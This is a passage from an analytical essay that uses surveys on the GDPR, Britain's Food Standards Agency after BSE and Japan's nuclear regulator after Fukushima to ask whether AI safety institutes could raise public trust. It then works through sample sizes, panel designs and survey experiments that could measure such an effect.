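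The autumn survey therefore included an experiment. A random half of the sample read half a page about people's rights under the GDPR. A quarter read about the rights of airline passengers, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated Google and Facebook a second time. Reading about the GDPR made no detectable difference to the ratings.

Farrell repeated both analyses and got the same results, then tried a method that adjusted for each person's first rating. With this method, reading about the GDPR raised trust in Google by 0.083 points out of 10 and in Facebook by 0.069, each with a margin of error of about 0.09. The true effects could be zero and are unlikely to exceed 0.2 points. The Swiss AI label raised trust by about 0.9 points on the same scale. Both studies asked people the same question twice in one sitting, which Farrell notes could bias the answers in either direction.

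Farrell's figures also show how easily a false effect can appear. In the second ratings alone, people who had read about the GDPR trusted Facebook 0.26 points more than the others, a statistically significant difference. But that group happened to trust Facebook more before reading anything, and most of the difference disappeared once Farrell allowed for this.

Reading about the law may even have worried some people. Those who read the text were 7.6% less comfortable with Facebook sharing their data for commercial purposes. Farrell ran the same analysis for five other combinations of organisation and purpose and found no effect, so this one result could be chance. But it is plausible, because reading about your rights over your data can also remind you what companies can do with it.

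The last interviews took place in November 2018, less than six months after the law took effect, so regulators had had little time to fine anyone. Awareness of the law was also limited. Farrell cites a 2019 EU survey of more than 27,000 people in which 36% had heard of the GDPR and knew what it was. The German study is therefore a good test of whether a law's existence and promises raise trust, but not of whether years of enforcement would.

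A year after the GDPR took effect, two of its critics, Castro and Chivot (2019), cited a different survey in which Europeans' trust in the internet was at its lowest in a decade. They argued that policymakers should stop assuming that more regulation builds trust. The trend is evidence against the more optimistic predictions, but it doesn't show that the law had no effect, because trust might have fallen further without it. People may also distrust "the internet" because of fraudsters or false news, which data protection law does little about.

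### A sudden rise in Britain

British figures from the same period are much more favourable to the law. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, pays for a regular survey of how much people trust companies and organisations to store and use their personal information. The table combines two Harris Interactive reports, both titled *Information Rights Strategic Plan* (2018 and 2019), with two Research Live news reports, *UK public split over trust in organisations’ use of data* (2020) and *Three in 10 people trust companies to guard personal data* (2021).

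| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (4 or 5) | 21% | 34% | 32% | 27% | 28% |
| Low (1 or 2) | 38% | 37% | 38% | 28% | 29% |
| High minus low | −17 | −3 | −6 | −1 | −1 |

The share of people reporting high trust rose by 13 percentage points between 2017 and July 2018, two months after the GDPR took effect. The information commissioner said the new laws had helped, according to Out-Law (2018), a legal news service.

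Other answers in the same survey suggest that the true rise was much smaller. People also rated eight kinds of organisation separately, including the health service, banks, online shops and social messaging platforms. High trust in these rose by 1 to 7 points, with an average of about 4, which is hard to reconcile with a 13-point rise for organisations in general. A separate question about trusting businesses with personal information also showed only a slight rise.

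A change of pollster may explain some of the jump. Savanta's *Information Commissioner's Office* attributes the earlier survey to the polling company ComRes, and Harris Interactive took over in 2018. The two companies may have recruited different kinds of people or laid out the question differently. The share giving the middle score of 3 fell from 41% to 30% in 2018, then rose to 45% in 2020. These swings look more like a result of how the survey was run than of events in the news.

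The trend after 2018 was mixed. High trust had lost about half of its gain by 2021, which suggests that the effect faded. But low trust also fell, so the balance between them was slightly better in 2021 than in 2018.

People were no more satisfied with legal protections for personal information after the new law. Among those with an opinion, 38% agreed in 2017 that current laws protect personal information sufficiently, and 37% agreed in 2018. Among all respondents, the share who agreed rose from 30% to 33% and the share who disagreed rose from 49% to 57%, because fewer people answered "don't know".

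Some people did say that they trusted companies because of the law. In 2019, Harris Interactive asked everyone with high trust for their main reason. The most common answer was good past experience (15%), but 13% mentioned legal protection and another 5% the GDPR. Those two legal answers account for 18% of the people with high trust, who were 32% of the public, so about 6% of the public gave a legal reason. That is the most direct sign in the British data of regulation leading people to trust companies, although people don't always know why they trust something. Among people with low trust, 31% gave lost or stolen data as their reason.

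Confidence in the regulator itself was modest. In 2019, 42% agreed that the data protection regulator was acting in the public interest, but only 30% were confident that it could enforce the law, and 35% were not. Nobody had asked these questions before the GDPR, so any change since then cannot be measured.

More visible enforcement might not have helped, even though 61% put fines for misusing data among the three measures that would most increase their trust. Even more people, 67%, chose a legal requirement to tell customers about data breaches, which the GDPR had already introduced for serious breaches. Many people evidently didn't know they already had the protection they were asking for, and it had done little for their trust.

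Eight years after the law took effect, trust was not clearly improving. In the ICO's 2026 survey of more than 7,800 adults, more than a quarter said their trust in organisations using their data had declined over the past year, even though awareness of information rights had risen (MLex, *Trust in organizations’ use of personal data declines, UK privacy regulator says*, 2026).

### Food safety after mad cow disease

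BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. In 1996, after officials had said for years that beef was safe, the British government accepted that people had probably caught a human form of it. The Food Standards Agency took over responsibility for food safety in April 2000, with powers to set and enforce standards.

No survey shows what people thought of food regulation just before the agency opened. The agency's yearly survey, Consumer Attitudes to Food, began in October 2000, and a minister acknowledged in Parliament that there were no similar earlier surveys (Hansard, 2002). The series can show how opinion changed under the agency, but not whether people trusted it more than its predecessor.

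People came to know and trust the agency fairly quickly. In the first survey, 52% viewed it positively, according to the trade news site Just Food. In the second, published in February 2002 and reported in Hansard, 71% of consumers had heard of the agency and about 80% of those trusted it, or about 57% of all consumers. Only 13% said they weren't confident in its role in protecting health. The 52% and the 57% come from different questions, so they don't show a rise.

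Concern about food changed much less evenly. The BSE and meat figures come from FoodNavigator's *BSE concerns on the wane* (2004), and the other two come from Just Food.

| Share concerned about | 2000 | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSE | 61% | 42% (2003) | −19 |
| Raw beef | 53% | 38% (2003) | −15 |
| Raw meat | 70% | 63% (2003) | −7 |
| Genetically modified food | 43% | 36% (2002) | −7 |
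| Food safety in general | 71% | 68% (2002) | −3 |

Concern fell most about the disease behind the crisis and about beef, the food that carried it. The agency may have persuaded people that beef was now safe. It is equally possible that the scare was fading on its own and that concern would have fallen under the old ministry too. Concern about food safety in general fell by only 3 points, and it should have fallen further if trust in the agency had spread to food as a whole.

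Many people evidently trusted the agency and went on worrying. If about 57% trusted it and 68% were concerned about food safety a year later, at least a quarter must have done both, assuming that trust hadn't fallen in between. Someone can think that the inspectors are good and still worry about what is in their food.

General concern about food took several more years to fall. According to PotatoPro's *Latest Food Standards Agency survey suggests increased consumer confidence around many food* (2008), the number of people worried about food poisoning, additives and food safety in general had been steady since 2000 and dipped for the first time in the survey published in February 2008. Anyone evaluating the agency after three or even five years would have found that the public trusted it but was almost as worried about food as before.

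Just Food reported that salt had become the top concern in the 2004 survey and that BSE had receded. If the agency's own advice on diet contributed to this change, the agency was doing its job by making people more concerned. An AI institute that taught people to check what chatbots tell them might also raise the level of concern found in surveys.

Visible enforcement doesn't seem to explain why people liked the agency at first. In October 2000, 90% thought it should use its powers to intervene, but only a quarter realised it enforced standards as well as setting them, so at least half of those who viewed it positively didn't know about its enforcement role. Advice may have mattered more. Three-quarters of the people who had received information from the agency thought it reliable. This is probably the most encouraging result here for AI institutes, because they can publish reliable information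 without new laws.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Before the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, Japan had 54 working reactors, which supplied about 30% of its electricity, according to ERIA, an economic research institute for East Asia. The nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 the government replaced that regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is more independent and can keep a reactor shut until it meets stricter safety standards.

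The new regulator started with very little public trust. In a spring 2012 survey of 700 adults, Pew Research Center (2012) found that 12% of Japanese thought their national government was having a good influence on the country, down from 50% five years earlier. TEPCO, the company that owned the plant, did even worse, with 94% rating its influence as bad.

The Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization (JAERO), which promotes public understanding of nuclear energy, has surveyed opinion almost every year since 2006. The table shows its results by fiscal year, which starts in April. The 2010 survey came before the accident.

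| Share who | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust national and local government on nuclear power | 33% | 11% | 10% | 8% |
| Trust experts and others who work in the nuclear field | 34% | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| Think nuclear power is necessary | 77% | 38% | 36% | 25% |

More than a year after the NRA opened, all three figures were lower than before it existed. JAERO changed the wording of the question about necessity in 2013, so the last fall in that row may partly reflect the new wording. JAERO also treats differences of less than 5 points as unremarkable, and the latest falls in the first two rows are smaller than that. Still, there was no sign of recovery. The question about government doesn't mention the NRA, and some people may have trusted the new regulator while distrusting the rest of the government.

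People's reasons for distrusting the government suggest why a new regulator wasn't enough. Of those who distrusted it on nuclear power in 2013, 71% said it disclosed too little, 61% said it wasn't honest, and 61% said its management and safety measures were inadequate. The NRA had addressed the first complaint by adopting a policy of openness on the day it was founded. But information that officials put online doesn't necessarily reach people. When JAERO asked in 2012 which websites people used for information about nuclear power, 7% named government sites and 73% named search engines.

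Few people trusted the government, and only 8% of those who did gave disclosure as a reason. In a commentary on the results, Hiroshi Kimura, a member of the survey's advisory group, noted that people who trusted the authorities mostly mentioned expert knowledge or simply wanting to trust them. An AI institute that published everything might therefore avoid the distrust that secrecy can cause, but still need to give people another reason to rely on it.

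Opinion of nuclear power later improved. JAERO reported in 2022 that the share of people who associated it with the words "cannot be trusted" fell between 2017 and 2021, as did opposition to restarting reactors. By October 2024, 58% accepted using nuclear power for the time being, according to JAERO.

The NRA may deserve some credit, but the answers to JAERO's questions on restarts make it hard to give it much. Between 2017 and 2021, positive views overtook negative ones on whether reactors had met the new safety standards, as we would expect if trust had spread from the regulator to the industry. But the same reversal happened on the questions about a stable electricity supply and the economy, which have little to do with the regulator. Unlike better regulation, a general softening of opinion explains all three reversals.

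Awareness of the NRA has fallen from about 70–80% just after its founding to around 50%, according to an evaluation of publicity work published by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026). Over the same period, nuclear power became more acceptable to the public. The NRA could still have helped by making reactors safer, since people can benefit from years without an accident even if they don't know the regulator's name. It is much less likely that acceptance rose because people were reassured to know a good regulator exists.

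In the same evaluation's online survey of 7,100 people, 38% trusted the NRA as a source of information about nuclear matters. The figure was 50% among people who had heard of it and 22% among people who hadn't. The evaluation concludes that making the NRA better known would make it more trusted. That may be true, but people who follow public affairs, and so are more likely to have heard of the NRA, may be more trusting to begin with. And the 22% had never heard of the body they said they trusted, so they seem to have answered without having a real opinion of it.

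The NRA can keep reactors shut, but its work is still not widely understood. In discussion groups held for the evaluation in December 2025, most of the 30 participants knew about reactors restarting, but few understood how the decisions were made or the NRA's role in them.

### When trust would have recovered anyway

Governments often create regulators after a disaster, when trust is unusually low. ERIA notes that trust in nuclear energy drops after accidents and that in many countries it has improved in the following years. A regulator created when trust is lowest will therefore seem to have raised it, even if the regulator had no effect.

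Suppose that 60% of people normally trust an industry, and a scandal cuts this to 30%. The government then founds a regulator, and five years later trust is back to 50%. Comparing trust before and after the regulator was founded would suggest that it raised trust by 20 points. But if trust would have recovered to 45% anyway as memories of the scandal faded, the regulator raised it by only 5 points.

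The food figures are the most vulnerable to this problem, because concern fell furthest where the crisis had been worst. Recovery can also be slow to start, as it was in Japan, so a short study might make a regulator look ineffective when trust was still falling because of the accident. The German study of the GDPR largely avoids the problem, because any general recovery would have appeared both in people who had heard of the law and in people who hadn't.

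For food and nuclear power, it would help to have a comparison country that went through a similar crisis but founded no regulator. Such countries are hard to find because those with crises that severe have usually changed their regulators too.

### How far this applies to AI institutes

Most AI safety institutes were founded before any AI disaster comparable to BSE or Fukushima. Worry about AI was high in autumn 2023, so trust might have recovered somewhat on its own, but it hadn't collapsed. A later rise in trust would therefore be somewhat less likely to be just a return to normal. But the institutes also can't expect the large improvements that follow a collapse, and they lack the publicity that a crisis brings. Within roughly two years of opening, the food agency and the NRA were each known to about seven in ten people or more, probably because people remembered why they existed.

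All three cases involve legal powers that most AI institutes lack, yet the effects on trust in industry were small, slow or impossible to separate from other causes. A body that tests models by invitation is unlikely to do better. The EU AI Office can fine companies, so the GDPR is its closest precedent, and the early German results suggest that the office's new powers alone won't make Europeans trust AI companies more.

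The food agency probably had an advantage over AI institutes in earning trust, because people eat every day and can see over several years that nobody they know has fallen ill from beef. Most people would never observe some of the dangers that AI institutes test for, such as help with making weapons, so an institute could succeed for a decade without giving them any experience to base their trust on.

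If a serious AI accident happens, the institutes may be in the same position as Japan's old nuclear regulator, which was already in charge when the Fukushima accident happened and trust collapsed. A body without enforcement powers might get less of the blame. When Harris Interactive asked Britons in 2019 who should be held responsible if a company lost their data, 83% named the company and only 16% a regulator. But after Fukushima people blamed both the company and the government, and an institute that had tested the AI system before an accident would have to explain what it found.

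## A study that could detect the effect

A poll of 1,000 people, repeated a year later with a different 1,000, can reliably detect a change in trust of about 6 percentage points. A safety institute's effect on trust across a whole country is probably much smaller. To measure it, researchers would need either far larger samples or a study in which they tell a randomly chosen group about the institute and track who has heard of it.

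### How many people a survey needs

When trust is near 50%, comparing two separate samples takes this many people in each:

n = 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ d²

Here d is the change to detect, as a proportion, so 5 points is 0.05. If a share p of people trust something, the variance of one answer is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%. Comparing two waves adds the variance of both, which gives the 0.5.

The 7.85 depends on the error rates researchers accept. With a 5% test, a survey has a 5% chance of showing a significant change when trust hasn't changed. To be significant, a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. Power is the chance of detecting a real change. For 80% power, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Adding 1.96 and 0.84 and squaring the sum gives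 about 7.85.

A difference-in-differences study compares four samples instead of two, so the 0.5 becomes 1 and the required sample doubles.

| Change to detect | One country, people per wave | Two countries, people per country per wave |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 78,500 |

The bottom right figure means 314,000 interviews in total, but most of the polls on AI and trust questioned 1,000 to 2,000 people each. If trust rose by 1 point, two polls of 1,000 would have about a 7% chance of detecting the rise. Studies this weak are common in political science. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues examined 16,649 statistical tests in the field and found that the median test had about 10% power.

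Real polls are also less precise than the formula assumes. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. The difference probably comes from weighting, and it makes the poll only as precise as a random sample of about 540 people. If other polls lose as much precision, every number in the table should almost double.

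The launch of ChatGPT gives an idea of how much public opinion can change. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents before the launch and about 1,500 after it. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. A survey of that size can detect a 7-point change, but a testing institute would probably change opinion less than ChatGPT did.

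### What low awareness does to the numbers

If an institute affects only the people who have heard of it, the change in national trust is the share who have heard of it multiplied by the change among them. If 10% have heard of an institute and this raises their trust by 10 points, national trust rises by 1 point. A survey would need 39,000 people per wave to detect that rise, even though the effect on those who have heard of the institute is quite large. If only 5% have heard of it, national trust rises by half a point and the survey would need 157,000 people per wave.

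Ten per cent is a realistic figure for public awareness. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that in January 2026, two months after Australia announced its institute, 9% of 2,010 Australian adults had heard of the institute or the National AI Plan. The question combined the two, so the share who knew of the institute may have been lower. Only 4% said they had recently seen or heard anything about new government plans on AI.

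The same survey shows how large an effect a normal tracker could miss. The share of Australians who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits was 46% in both August 2025, before the announcement, and January 2026. If each wave had about 2,000 people, the smallest change the survey could reliably detect was 4.4 points. To produce a change that large, the announcement would have had to change the minds of about half of the people who had heard of the institute or the plan for it.

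Awareness of technical bodies can be low even when people strongly approve of their work. In a 2023 survey, 95% of Britons who gave an opinion said it was important to have an independent body that speaks out against the misuse of statistics. *Public confidence in ONS remains high as trust in civil service dips* (Markson, 2024) reports that only 22% had heard of the UK Statistics Authority and 18% of its regulatory arm. If an AI institute became as well known as the authority and had the same 10-point effect on people who had heard of it, national trust would rise by about 2 points.

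### Questioning the same people twice

Researchers need fewer people if they use a panel, meaning that they survey the same people each time. With separate samples, trust can seem to rise because the second sample happens to include more trusting people. A panel removes much of this error. Let r be the correlation between people's answers in the two waves, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. The required sample is 1 − r times as large as with separate samples. If r is 0.6, detecting a 1-point change takes about 15,700 people instead of 39,000.

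A panel also shows who heard of the institute between the waves, which reduces the required sample even further. If 10% again heard of it and their trust rose by 10 points as a result, comparing their change with everyone else's would take a panel of only about 1,750, because the other 90% would no longer dilute the effect. But as in the German study of the GDPR, the people who heard the news may differ from those who didn't, and their trust may have been rising anyway.

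Ideally, researchers would run the first wave before an institute opens. Where an institute already exists, they could start a panel before it gains new powers or publishes a major finding. The institute would have to tell them roughly when to expect the finding. It could also choose the publication week at random, so that ministers couldn't time the news to suit themselves.

The survey should ask about trust in AI systems, AI companies and the government as regulator before it mentions the institute, because the institute's name might affect the answers. It should then show a list of organisations and ask which ones people have heard of. Caltech (2026) asked 2,187 registered American voters this kind of question in March 2026, using the names of ten real technology and AI companies. The list for this study would include the institute and an invented body. If 12% said they had heard of the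 institute and 5% said they had heard of the invented body, true awareness of the institute would be closer to 7%. People would then rate their trust in both, with "don't know" as an option.

Asking people about an institute teaches them its name, so by the second survey the panel would know more about it than the public does. A fresh sample should therefore answer the second survey too. If the panel's awareness rose much more than the fresh sample's level would suggest, the first survey would be the likely reason.

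Suitable panels already exist. Sobolev (2025) studied trust in medical AI using responses from 10,035 adults in the Understanding America Study, a panel run by the University of Southern California. Larger surveys are possible with a government's help. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's statistics agency to survey 100,000 workers about ChatGPT, and 29% responded. Even about 29,000 responses would be too few to detect a 1-point change between two separate samples.

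### Telling a random group about the institute

A survey experiment would address the problem that people who hear of an institute already differ from those who don't. After the panel's second wave, researchers would randomly divide its members into three groups. The first would read a short, accurate account of the institute, including that the institute can't block models and doesn't certify them as safe. The second would read the same account and a real finding about a fault in an AI system. The third would read about an unrelated public body, such as the weather service.

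In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) ran a similar experiment on the Understanding America Study panel. They randomly assigned 1,491 people to read about advances in AI or about other scientific advances in the same fields, and found that people trusted the AI advances less. They registered the experiment publicly about a month before it began. The panel paid people $2 for every three minutes, so paying 10,000 people for a six-minute survey would cost $40,000.

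*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) recommends at least 700 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations with 80% power. For a yes-or-no question with answers near 50%, that effect is 7.5 percentage points. A panel of 10,000 divided into three equal groups could detect an effect of 3.4 points. If 30% of each group dropped out before a follow-up survey, the follow-up could still detect an effect of 4.1 points.

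The follow-up should take place several months later, because the effects of information tend to fade. Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read an expert forecast about a recession. Their expectations moved about a third of the way towards the forecast, but two weeks later the shift was only about an eighth of the way. Researchers can present the follow-up as a separate survey to hide its purpose.

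People may also learn a fact without changing their attitudes. In another experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, information about social mobility made people much more pessimistic about poor children's chances but had almost no average effect on which policies they supported. Similarly, people might learn that an institute is competent and trust AI no more than before.

Together, the panel and the experiment could estimate a national effect too small for either to detect alone. If learning about the institute raised trust in AI by 4 points in the experiment, and 10% of people in the panel had learned about it, the national effect would be about 0.4 points. This assumes that people who learn about the institute on their own react like people who read about it in a survey. They may react less, because a headline is easier to ignore, or more, because they chose to read the story.

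### When news breaks during a survey

If something important happens while a survey is under way, researchers can compare the people interviewed before the news with those interviewed after it. This comparison costs little and measures how people react to real events, over a period short enough to exclude most slow changes in opinion.

Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, explain that the comparison assumes the event is the only relevant thing that changed and the date of a person's interview is unrelated to their opinions. They show how these assumptions can fail using a French survey that was under way when the magazine Charlie Hebdo was attacked in January 2015. People interviewed after the attack were 0.88 points more satisfied with the government on a scale from 0 to 10, but they were also younger, better educated and harder to reach. When the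 researchers used only interviews within 20 days of the attack and adjusted for the remaining differences, the effect was 1.07 points, with the sample reduced from 1,867 people to 301.

Geography can cause a similar problem. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a UCLA thesis, points out that interviewers may finish one region before starting another, so people interviewed before and after an event may live in different places. Pollsters can reduce the problem by inviting a random batch of people each day. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores combining the method with panel data, which could show whether the two groups already differed in an earlier wave.

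The method suits a sudden finding better than the opening of an institute, which governments usually announce in advance. The news also has to reach most of the public. With 1,000 interviews before a finding and 1,000 after it, the survey could detect a change of at least 6.3 points. If 69% of people followed the story, the share that followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, trust among them would have to change by about 9 points for the survey to detect a change. If 10% followed it, trust among them would have to change by 63 points, which is hardly possible.

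A single result would also need repeating with other findings. *Fitting z-curves to estimate the size of the UESD file drawer* (Frese, 2024) analysed 1,095 estimates from studies of this type. Most of the statistically significant estimates would probably hold up in a repeat study, but many results showing no effect seem to have gone unpublished.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a rise

Researchers should register their analysis plan before they collect data. Otherwise, they could ask about four objects of trust, look at several age groups and report whichever result was most striking. The main measure should be trust in AI systems, since a rise in trust in the institute alone wouldn't show that people trust AI more.

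The plan also has to say how small an effect is too small to matter. If researchers choose 2 points, they could read the results like this:

| Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +1 to +7 | Trust rose |
| 0 points | −1.5 to +1.5 | No effect large enough to matter |
| −4 points | −7 to −1 | Trust fell |
| +2 points | −3 to +7 | Unclear |

The study behind the last result was too small to establish whether there was an effect, though an institute's supporters could easily call the result a rise and its critics could call it no effect. Showing no effect takes a large sample too. If the true effect were zero, two separate waves would need about 13,000 people each for an 80% chance of an interval entirely between −2 and +2.

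The plan also needs a rule for "don't know" answers. NatCen's *Public Confidence in Official Statistics* reports that 87% of people who gave an opinion trusted Britain's statistics office in 2023. If an institute became better known and more people rated it, a percentage calculated this way could fall without anyone losing trust. The plan should therefore require researchers to also report the percentage of all respondents who trust the institute.

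### Whether trust follows the findings

If calibrated trust is the goal, researchers also need to know whether people trust a system more after a good test result and less after a bad one.

Researchers could test whether people respond to an institute's findings by giving randomly chosen groups accurate summaries of real findings about named systems. The American centre's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 could be used because they name the models. Before the survey, independent experts would grade each finding from very reassuring to very worrying. If people respond to the findings, their trust should rise after reassuring ones and fall after worrying ones, and it should fall further for a serious fault than for a minor one. If trust rose by the same amount whatever the finding, people would be reacting to the fact that a government had tested the system and ignoring the result.

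The survey should also ask about qualities that the institute didn't test. If people read that a chatbot is hard to trick into helping with a cyberattack and then trust its medical advice more, the institute's work has given them false confidence.

### The slower route through experts and companies

Supporters of safety institutes could object that all of this misses the effect, because an institute could raise trust even among people who don't know it exists. Most people have never heard of the engineers who inspect bridges, but they trust bridges because bridges rarely fall down. Similarly, an institute might find a fault and tell the company, which fixes it before anyone is harmed. Officials might also use the institute's advice when they choose AI tools for hospitals. People would then come to trust AI through good experiences with it.

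This objection is serious because neither the awareness calculation nor an experiment that describes the institute would capture such an effect. The claim can still be tested, but researchers would have to measure each step separately.

Researchers could start with the people who use the institute's findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) presents an AI survey of national security professionals, including former senior American officials and retired military officers. Researchers could run a similar survey every year, asking officials, company safety staff and hospital technology managers whether they had read the institute's findings and which decisions they had changed as a result. Some of these groups are small enough that researchers could try to question nearly everyone in them.

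Researchers should check what people say about their own decisions against records. Institutes could report how many serious faults they found, how many the companies fixed before release and how long the repairs took. Companies would have found some of those faults without help, so the records should also show which ones they already knew about.

The last step is to see whether people trust the tested products more. Comparing products works better than comparing countries, because a repaired chatbot is the same in London and Auckland. An institute can't test everything, so it could randomly choose which products of similar priority to test. A year later, researchers could compare the tested and untested products on harmful incidents and user trust. No institute should leave testing of the most dangerous models to chance, so the results would apply mainly to ordinary products.

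This effect could be small too. Suppose that each year 10% of users experience a serious fault that lowers their trust by 10 points, and that testing prevents a fifth of these faults. After one year, average trust would be 0.2 points higher than without testing. If a different 10% were affected each year and the lost trust never returned, the benefit would reach 1 point after five years. A study of this route would therefore have to run much longer than one that only measures how people react to hearing about an institute.
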